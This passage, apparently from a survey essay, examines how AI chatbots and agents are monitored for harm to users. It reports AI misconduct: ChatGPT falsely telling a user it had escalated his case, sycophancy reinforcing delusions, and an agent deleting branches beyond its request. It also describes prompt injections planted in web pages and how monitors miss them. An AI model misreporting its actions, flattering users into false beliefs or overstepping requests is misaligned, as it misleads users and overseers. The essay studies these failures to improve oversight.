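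One way to handle weak forecasts is to give uncertain cases their own label. *JANUS* (2026) predicts how an agent's task will continue and labels the whole trajectory safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. The third label is for cases where harm is a real possibility but not certain. As with Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, someone still has to decide what the system should do in those cases.

### Caution and the definition of failure

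Planning for the worst case can make a filter overestimate risk and forbid many actions. Baheri and Wei measured this on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. Their filter had to forbid half of the available moves to certify a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. Ten times as many recorded episodes narrowed the gap, lowering the certified risk to 2.3%.

The problem is harder with people because they can plausibly behave in many different ways. A chatbot that had to be safe for anything a user might conceivably do could hardly discuss medicines, knives or money. Bajcsy and Fisac propose narrowing the range by using language models to predict what a particular person might do in context. This would make the chatbot more useful, but the safety guarantee would depend on those predictions. If they left out a rare reaction, people who react that way would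 lose protection.

A predictive monitor also needs a definition of failure, which is simple to give for a budget but difficult for a friendship. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that the definition could come from general rules, common sense, a user's direct requests or needs inferred from a user's behaviour. Who should have the final say on the definition is a question of law and responsibility. ReGuard learns one definition during training, so a new limit may require more training.

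*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot safety filter whose constraint can be set in words while the robot is running. In tests, the filter kept the robot's arm away from an object the instruction ruled out and allowed contact with a harmless one. In a stacking task, it usually guided the arm to the correct block, but the robot completed the whole stack in the required order much less often. A user could in principle set a personal limit for a chatbot in the same way, such as "don't let me become dependent on you", but dependence is much harder to measure than the distance to an object.

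### From cars to conversations

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) applies the approach to emotional dependence on a chatbot. It divides a user's relationship with the chatbot into five stages, from using it as a tool to replacing human relationships with it, and counts the last stage as failure. Before each reply, the system estimates the user's current stage and chooses one of five strategies, ranging from encouraging companionship to directing the user towards other people.

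The system plans several replies ahead and tests each plan against three models of how the user might respond. It accepts a plan only if the risk of failure over the next eight turns stays below a limit under all three models. Among the acceptable first replies, it chooses the one that leaves open the largest number of safe and useful continuations. It plans again after the user's next message.

The researchers tested each method in 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns. They took some of the simulation's numbers from research on real chats. For example, a reply that encourages companionship makes the relationship 7.4 times as likely to escalate as a neutral reply does. They assumed the escalation rate after a neutral reply because they found no published figure.

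Planning ahead helped more when protective replies were less effective. When these replies could easily reverse an unhealthy attachment, 2.7% of conversations ended in failure with the planner, compared with 3.3% with a filter that remembered the conversation but looked only one turn ahead, and 2.7% with a filter that used only the latest message. When protective replies were weaker, the planner's failure rate was still 2.7%, but the rate for the filter with memory rose to 17.8%. The planner and the filter with memory had almost the same helpfulness score. These results are for two-reply plans and a 5% risk limit.

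This fits the example of the car approaching traffic. A driver with excellent brakes can wait until the danger is close, but one with poor brakes has to slow down early. The simulation cannot show which case is closer to real conversations, or therefore whether a chatbot company would gain much from planning ahead. Always choosing the safest plan led to no failures in the simulation, but it was too cautious. When protective replies worked well, it reduced the helpfulness score from 0.67 to about 0.25.

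The planner achieved its low failure rate even though its best estimate of the relationship stage was wrong on 44% of turns in the main simulation. It could still choose cautious replies because it accounted for several possible stages and several models of the user. But the simulated users behaved much like one of those models, and a real person might not resemble any of them.

Only one part of the study used real messages. It tested how well language models could detect signs such as loneliness or affection for the chatbot in 177 messages from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Other language models supplied the answers counted as correct. The planner never chose a reply to a real person, and Picano and Niyato write that the method still needs validation on records of real interactions over time. Those records would have to cover people's lives outside the chat, because the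 planner is meant to prevent the loss of human relationships.

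## Comparing what an AI does with what its user wants

Picano and Niyato's planner may steer a user towards friends when the user would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Whether this is aligned with the user depends on whether the monitor compares the output with the user's instructions, intention or interests. An output follows the user's instructions if it does what the request says. It serves the user's intention if it achieves what the user was trying to do. It serves the user's interests if it leaves the user better off, judged by a standard such as health, savings or the user's own values.

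Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up" a folder, and the agent deletes everything older than a year, including tax records. The agent has followed one reading of the instruction, but the user only wanted the clutter gone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident, in which a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

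Instructions and interests can also conflict. After two unanswered emails, a man decides that a colleague is plotting to get him fired, and he asks a chatbot to confirm it. Agreeing follows his instruction and may serve his intention if he only wants comfort, but it is against his interests if he is wrong and confronts the colleague.

People can disagree about what is in a user's interests. Suppose an experienced climber who knows the dangers asks an AI to help plan a solo winter ascent. A good plan follows her instruction and serves her intention. It exposes her to serious injury, but it also lets her live as she chooses.

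A monitor can read a user's instruction in the text, but it has to infer the user's intention. The AI can check that inference by asking the user. Asking is less useful for finding out what is in the user's interests, because the man with the unanswered emails would probably say that agreement is good for him.

### Reviewing an agent's work

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly. The system therefore concerns the user's instructions and intentions more than the user's interests. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the system covers the company's Astra models in ChatGPT, in the coding tool Codex and in the API, which developers use to build the models into their own software.

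The system reviews the model's actions and the reasoning it writes while deciding what to do. It looks for misread instructions where the consequences could be serious, such as when the model is accessing or transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. Deleting tax records because of a misread instruction would count, but summarizing them clumsily would not.

For developers, coverage depends on how their software sends requests, because the system can stop a conversation only if it can detect that a new request continues an earlier one.

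| Type of request | Monitored | Stopped automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | No, but the developer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

When the system blocks a request, the developer's software receives an error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation", sometimes after part of the reply has arrived. OpenAI tells developers to stop further actions in that conversation, keep the records and have a person compare the agent's work with what the user intended. It also tells them not to retry automatically. The API offers no general way to resume the conversation.

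ChatGPT users have more options. If the system pauses a chat, the user can read its findings and sometimes let the agent continue. The monitor stays on and can pause the chat again. In some cases, such as on a phone, the system ends the chat without a detailed explanation, and the user cannot resume it.

Developers can also have alerts sent to their own servers. The first message contains only an identification number, which the developer uses to retrieve the alert. The alert identifies the request and may give the type of concern, but it includes no transcript or full report. It also records whether the system registered a block, but the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

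The review does not delay the agent's actions, so the tax records may be gone before the system flags a problem, and stopping the conversation does not restore them. A flag is a reason to investigate, but OpenAI says it does not establish that the agent acted against instructions or that the user broke a policy. The company acknowledges that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but its documentation gives no rates for either. OpenAI still recommends human approval for consequential actions.

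### Checking actions against the user's goal

Meta has published AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to compare an agent's reasoning, actions and output with the goal in the user's first message. The system stops the agent if they diverge from that goal. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) described the check as "still experimental".

*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. These attacks tried to redirect the agent to someone else's goal. An agent that deletes too much during a requested clean-up may be harder to catch, because deleting files is related to what the user asked for.

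*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. An action is aligned if it serves the user's instruction and nobody else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be understood as helping with the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still be aligned.

Researchers collected 2,264 actions by agents that operate computers. Three people labelled each action, and their agreement was high (kappa of 0.84). Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 followed malicious instructions planted in places such as web pages. The rest were accidents or irrelevant steps, some of which the researchers had deliberately inserted into ordinary tasks.

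DeAction, the paper's own monitor, first approves actions that are clearly necessary for the task. For the others, a language model looks for planted instructions, works out what the action does, predicts its outcome and compares it with the user's goal. If the monitor flags the action, it explains why and the agent tries again. This table compares DeAction with two earlier checks, all using GPT-5.1 Thinking.

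| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% |
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% |

In this test, 44% of the actions were misaligned. DeAction's results imply a false-alarm rate of about 7%, so if only 1 action in 100 were misaligned, about 10% of its alarms would be correct.

In live tests with attacks, DeAction reduced the attackers' success rate against an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6%. On ordinary tasks, the agent's success rate fell slightly, from 42.9% to 40.7%. Across all the live tests, agents eventually corrected 78% of the flagged actions. The checks took an average of 7.2 seconds per step, about a quarter of the total time. Ning and colleagues found that accidents and irrelevant steps were harder to detect than actions that followed planted instructions.

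### What did the user authorise?

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a classifier to check whether the user authorised riskier actions before they run. This is a stricter test than whether an action relates to the user's goal. The classifier's input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or command results.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees and found a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. It also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

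In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly authorise overwriting the code's history. When Anthropic removed the user's messages from the input, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested, so the messages mainly help it avoid false alarms.

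A company could instead ask the user to approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One of the approval requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

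The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Claude Code users also approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. Most of those requests are probably safe, but the high rate suggests that many people click "approve" without reading, which would make approval weak evidence of what they intend.

Agents with long-term memory can also apply an instruction for longer than the user intended. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated ordinary conversations with personal agents and found that the agents could turn a one-off request into a lasting habit, such as asking for confirmation less often. The researchers tested a monitor that reviewed changes to the agents' memory after each conversation and reversed dangerous ones. It brought their harm score close to zero but raised many false alarms.

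### Loss of autonomy in 1.5 million conversations

When a chatbot encourages a false belief, there may be no action to check. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which people might lose some of their autonomy. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This standard concerns the person's interests, but it is based largely on the person's own values.

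Those values rarely appear in a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped conversation summaries so the researchers could look for patterns without reading individual chats.

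Anthropic's account of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Potential problem | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs, as when the chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements, as when the user relies on it to decide what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions, as when the user hands over personal decisions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

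More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreement when the human chose "severe". The rates are therefore rough, and they apply to one company's chatbot.

In some severe cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance or wrote a user's romantic messages word for word. Users usually asked for this help. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained evidence that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and about 1 in 5,600 contained evidence that the user had acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, since many people would not return to the same conversation to report what happened.

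The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, partly because the method counted expressions of regret among those signs. It remained above average when users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them.

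People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, the result for false beliefs shows a weakness in using approval to measure users' interests, since people may be grateful for advice that misled them.

### Flattery and approval

Experiments can compare replies more directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, which tended to flatter and agree with them, or a non-sycophantic one. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

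The experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. Some participants may also have been right about their conflict. The effects on participants' judgements were larger in a companion experiment that used invented conflicts where other people had judged the user to be wrong. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports that even one interaction reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

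Flattering advice can be better than no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot favoured arguments for the user's initial view, but among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who consulted it ended up closer together than those who received no advice. The advice also slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer.

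The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with less flattering advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering advice with no advice. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, it did less to make people's choices similar. Users also found that version less useful and enjoyable, so user approval can discourage excessive flattery.

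Users do not always approve of the more accurate AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of a chatbot. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, a version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. In separate studies with about 400 people, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The studies detected no difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished writing, but with about 50 people per version in each study, they could have missed small effects.

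Benefits that people feel immediately may not last. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot over several weeks. Sycophantic replies made them feel good at the time but did not increase their intellectual humility or their connection to people in their lives. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users valued flattery as emotional support, while others thought constant validation could isolate people.

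Disapproval may be a more useful signal than approval. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. A monitor could check a conversation more closely when the user complains, but it should not treat satisfaction as proof that a reply was good for the user.

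### Protecting people from their own choices

If a user's approval cannot substitute for their interests, someone else has to help define those interests, and the user may object. The climber could reasonably say that she asked for a route, not protection. Sharma and colleagues partly support this objection. They argue that people must discover their own values, so an AI that replaces a user's judgement with its own can disempower the user even when the aim is to help. They also point out that relying on someone else's judgement, as patients do with doctors, is not harmful in itself.

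One reply is to intervene only to prevent severe and irreversible harm. People can often correct smaller mistakes themselves and may learn from them. Auto mode takes a similar approach to agents, focusing on actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. For people in an acute crisis, Sharma and colleagues say that immediate safety should come before empowerment.

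Acting only on severe cases would greatly reduce the number of interventions. In the Claude study, about 28 times as many conversations had at least mild potential for distorted beliefs as had severe potential. But because severe cases are rare, most alarms could still be false, so a gentle question would be easier to justify than a refusal.

The limit does not settle the climber's case, because a fatal fall is severe and irreversible. A company that wants to respect her choice needs another condition, such as intervening only when a person does not understand the risk or temporarily cannot weigh it. The chatbot could check that she knows the avalanche forecast and then help her plan. It could also tell the man with the unanswered emails that his evidence is weak and leave the decision to him.

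Dependence is harder to handle because it can build up through small steps that each seem reversible. A monitor that intervenes only when harm is severe may act too late, but intervening early will interrupt many people who are content with how they use the chatbot. Early warnings would be less paternalistic if users had asked for them.

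## Where monitors sit and what they do after an alarm

A ChatGPT user can name a person for OpenAI to contact if the user seems to be in danger. An arrangement like this helps only if the alarm comes in time and somebody acts on it.

Suppose the man with the unanswered emails asks again whether his colleague is plotting against him. A monitor could check the chatbot's answer before he receives it or while it appears on his screen. It could also review the conversation afterwards, or look across all users for a rise in answers that confirm suspicions like his.

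| When the monitor runs | What it can use | Delay | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply appears | The request, the history and the complete reply | A wait before every reply | The user reading a harmful reply |
| While the reply streams | The request, the history and the words so far | A moment after the harmful part begins | The rest of the reply |
| After the fact, on one conversation | The whole conversation, including the user's reactions | Minutes to days | Later harm to the same user |
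| Across many users | Counts and patterns | Weeks or months | The same harm to other users |

A thorough check during the conversation can require a lot of computation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a real-time monitor for one-sided emotional attachments to a chatbot. A large language model evaluates every user message and every reply in several independent passes, each covering the whole dialogue so far. Unless the monitor can reuse earlier work, even one pass per message over a 100-message conversation means processing 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, compared with 100 if each pass covered only the newest message.

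Streaming checks are faster, but the user may already have read something harmful before the alarm. In the harder cases, where the model wrote out its reasoning first, Qwen3Guard caught about 67% of unsafe content within 128 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a chatbot writes 128 tokens in about 2.6 seconds, which is long enough for the man to read its confirmation that his colleague is plotting.

A later review can use evidence that did not exist when the reply appeared. In OpenAI's review of millions of conversations, AI judges found some problems because users described them and others because users' tone shifted slightly. They also found problems that users did not seem to notice. Such a review can improve the next version of the chatbot, but it comes too late to change the answer the man received.

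### Patterns across many users

Skumanich and Kim propose a way for an institution to monitor a deployed AI without tracking individuals or needing access to the model's internals. Software collects data such as response metadata, the structure of outputs and usage totals, but doesn't store the raw text. It combines the data over set periods and compares the results with a baseline. People then interpret any unusual patterns, decide what to do and record their decisions.

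The early warnings are sudden changes in the volume of output, similar structures in unrelated settings, artificial personas that persist across interactions, and similar content spreading between platforms. The framework excludes user profiles, tracking people between sessions and automatic enforcement. These limits protect privacy, but they also prevent anyone from using the framework to find and help the man with the unanswered emails. The institution could still retrain the model or redesign the interface, which might help later users.

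Skumanich and Kim propose the framework but report no test of it, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. A jump in the volume of essays could indicate a coordinated campaign, or it could occur because students are writing more in the week before exams.

Counting across users can reveal changes that are invisible in single chats. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 1,000, the expected count per million conversations would rise from about 770 to 1,000. Chance typically moves such a count by about √770, or 28, so the rise would stand out. In 10,000 conversations, the expected count would rise only from about 8 to 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

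Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for disempowerment became more common over time. This trend is worth investigating, but the trend alone doesn't show why it happened, because the model, its users and the topics they raise may all have changed.

### What a false alarm costs

After an alarm about one person, a company can intervene in many ways. This table lists eight, roughly from least to most intrusive.

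| Intervention | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Changed reply | A vaguer or less useful answer |
| Switch to another model | A slower answer or an unexplained change of tone |
| Crisis resources | Brief annoyance, and a habit of ignoring them if they appear often |
| Prompt to take a break | An interruption to work or to a helpful conversation |
| Ending the chat | Lost work, or the loss of someone's only outlet |
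| Human review | A stranger reads private messages |
| Notice to a contact or parent | Worry, embarrassment or a damaged relationship |
| Report to the police | A frightening visit, and possibly an arrest or the use of force |

The model can make some of these changes without a separate monitor. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help. ChatGPT refers them to the 988 crisis line in the US, Samaritans in the UK and a directory of helplines elsewhere. Switching models requires a separate decision. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a software router that redirects sensitive conversations to another model in real time.

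Break prompts take little effort to add, but OpenAI was slow to adopt them. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025) presented research with the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, this work gave safety researchers the idea of suggesting breaks during very long sessions. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed for months, until there were reports of severe effects on some users. ChatGPT may now suggest a break after extended use.

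The table's order will not suit everyone. For example, someone who talks to nobody else might suffer more from losing the chat than from having a stranger review it.

How sure a monitor should be before it acts depends on these costs. Let *p* be the probability that the case is real, *B* the benefit of intervening in a real case and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Intervening is worthwhile on average when

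$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose, in invented units, that a helpline link brings a benefit of 100 in a real case and a loss of 0.5 in a false one. The monitor should show the link whenever the probability of a real case exceeds about 0.5%. If human review brings a benefit of 200 and a loss of 20, the threshold is about 9%. For a police visit with a benefit of 1,000 and a loss of 500, it is 33%.

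In the earlier example, one remark about sleeplessness raised the estimated risk to about 1%, which by this reasoning justifies a helpline link but not a human review. Three independent signals raised it to about 20%, which justifies a human review but not a police visit.

Human review can also change the estimated probability that an alarm is real. If reviewers confirm 80% of real cases and 10% of false alarms, their confirmation multiplies the odds by 8 and raises a 20% probability to 67%. That is a good reason to have a person review the alarm before anyone contacts a friend or the police. The real gain could be smaller because reviewers usually read the same text as the software.

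### From consent to notification

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature for users who want someone to check on them. An adult user names one other adult, who receives an invitation explaining the role. The feature takes effect only if that person accepts within a week. The user can later change or remove the contact, and the contact can withdraw at any time.

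Automated systems then look for signs that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. If they find any, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to start the conversation.

According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI will not send the conversation to human reviewers or notify the contact unless the user has first been warned. The warning gives the user a chance to call the contact first, which may do more good than a message from a company. It may also lead some people to stop confiding in the chatbot, and then the chatbot and the monitor will get little new information about how they are doing.

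A small team of specially trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. If the reviewers also find a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

The sample message on OpenAI's help page names the user and gives only a general reason for the alert, that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It leaves out the transcript and any details of the chat, so the contact has to ask whether the user described a plan or a passing thought. The message also includes advice on how to help, and says that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe and that the system may have misread the conversation.

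If a reviewer mistakes a novelist's chapter for a confession, the friend's phone call will probably clear it up. But the friend may have spent an anxious hour trying to reach the novelist, who may then have to explain an unfinished book.

The one-hour aim covers only the review. The software may take several messages to raise an alarm, and a friend who is asleep may not read the notification until morning. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service. The feature is unavailable in business and education workspaces, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name as a contact.

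### Alerts to parents and the police

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in autumn 2025. A parent can link their account to their teenager's and adjust its settings, but cannot read the conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message, phone notification or all three. The alert contains only the information the parent needs to help keep the teenager safe.

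Unlike a trusted friend, a parent has authority over the user. A false alarm could lead to confiscated devices or make a teenager less willing to confide in anyone. Even a correct alert could do harm if the parent is the cause of the distress. The alerts can also fail to arrive, as Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

Trained staff at OpenAI read conversations flagged for possible danger to other people. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. Investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

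Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI can restore an account that it closed by mistake, but it cannot undo a police visit. According to Rijo, the company referred users to law enforcement over 200 times between July and September 2026, but that count does not show how many of the referrals were justified.

Calling the police can end in a death even when the concern is real. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, describes the death of Alex Taylor, who believed that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. ChatGPT's first replies to his threats appeared to encourage his anger, but then its safety filters activated and it urged him to seek help. His father called the police that day, hoping they would take Taylor for a psychiatric evaluation. Officers shot Taylor dead after he reportedly charged at them. OpenAI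 responded that ChatGPT can feel more personal than earlier technologies, which raises the stakes for vulnerable people, and that it was working to reduce such effects.

OpenAI did not call the police in that case. Still, anyone setting a threshold for referrals should consider the risk that a police response turns violent, as well as the risk of a false alarm.

### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours. Nolan reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and that he broke free of the delusion after about three weeks with help from Google's Gemini.

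Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He applied classifiers for replies that flatter users or reinforce delusions, which OpenAI had developed and released as part of its research with MIT. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed Brooks's "uniqueness".

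These percentages would be easier to interpret alongside figures for ordinary chats, since a chatbot may also agree steadily with someone planning a birthday party. But a monitor could have detected a large difference from far fewer than a million words. If the agreement classifier flagged, hypothetically, 30% of messages in ordinary chats, it would flag about 6 out of 20, compared with about 17 out of 20 at the rate in Brooks's transcripts.

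Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Adler ran the classifiers himself months later, and Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them. The analysis therefore shows that OpenAI had a suitable tool, but not that anyone at the company received an alarm and ignored it.

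OpenAI may not have had anyone assigned to receive an alarm about a user's self-harm or distress. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, another printing of the article about break prompts, reports that the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material at the time. They had not yet begun to look for self-harm or psychological distress.

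Brooks eventually raised the alarm himself by demanding that ChatGPT report its own behaviour. ChatGPT replied that it had escalated the conversation and that human reviewers would examine it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot escalate a conversation or request a human review. It also has no access to any flags that other systems raise. The false assurance was itself a safety failure, because a person who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it.

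Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. In one reply, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. In another, it discussed AI errors in general and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs down. After several emails, Brooks had no sign that his reports had reached anyone able to act on them. A better classifier would not have fixed this, because Brooks had already told the company what was wrong.

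OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved how the chatbot responds to distress, with advice from mental health experts, including by encouraging breaks and directing people to professional help. The statement Nolan quotes does not mention the support team. Milton (2026) reported in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks is suing OpenAI.

### Flags in the Raine lawsuit

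Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. According to Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*, the system flagged multiple messages for self-harm but did not intervene. The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from asking his family for help. These are allegations, not court findings.

If they are correct, the monitoring failed at a later stage than in the Brooks case, because a classifier detected the subject but its flags led to no effective intervention. Repeated flags on one subject may be partly redundant, but a series of them is still a strong reason for someone to read the conversation.

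After news of the lawsuit, OpenAI published its account of how ChatGPT handles crises, and Hashe reports that the company was working to improve its moderation systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is a particular problem because people in serious trouble may talk to a chatbot for hours. Adler suggests nudging users to end long sessions and start new ones, which could help if the safeguards work better in short chats. A new chat would also need some record of earlier danger, such as OpenAI's safety summaries.

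### More flags than people can read

Human reviewers can catch mistakes software makes, but only if they reach the conversation in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that sifts through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

OpenAI describes trained reviewers, restricted access to user information and the one-hour aim for Trusted Contact. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the one-hour aim applies to alerts about users who have set up a contact, and other flagged conversations could wait much longer.

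OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people a week for every 100 million users. If each review took 10 minutes, reviewing these cases would take roughly 25,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 625 people. False alarms and threats to others would add to this.

Even a small shortage of reviewers can produce long delays. Suppose that $\lambda$ flagged conversations arrive each hour and the team can review $\mu$ of them, in order of arrival. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$ and the queue starts empty, a conversation that arrives after *t* hours has to wait

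$$w(t) = \frac{\lambda - \mu}{\mu}\,t.$$

If 66 conversations arrive each hour and the team can review 60, the wait for a review is one hour after the first 10 hours. After a week, it is almost 17 hours, so someone who wrote to the chatbot on Sunday evening could wait until Monday afternoon. The team would still be reviewing 10 of every 11 conversations that arrive, so its output would look good in a monthly report despite the delay.

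A company can shorten its review queue by hiring more reviewers or raising the alarm threshold. A higher threshold lowers recall, so some people in danger never enter the queue. Sorting by urgency gets the worst cases read sooner, provided the scores reflect urgency. A score that measures only confidence about the topic could put a novelist's explicit chapter ahead of a frightened person's vague message.

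Some interventions can happen automatically while a conversation waits for human review. ChatGPT can show a helpline number immediately, but a trusted contact gets no alert until a reviewer has read the conversation.

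## How well monitors work and how that is measured

Most conversations in a review queue can be false alarms even when the monitor is accurate, because real cases are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of three serious problems in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
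| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would double-count them. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the shares have stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

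OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates a good deal. If a monitor with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* flags a share *q* of users, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and flags 0.25% of users. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, about 0.17% of users are real cases, but if the rate is 0.2%, only about 0.06% are. Having people read a random sample avoids this dependence on the monitor's false-alarm rate, but a sample of 10,000 users would contain only about 15 real cases.

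### One million users

Suppose a monitor checks one million users, 1,500 of whom (0.15%) are at risk. With a recall of 90%, it flags 1,350 of these people. Its precision depends on how many of the other 998,500 users it flags.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
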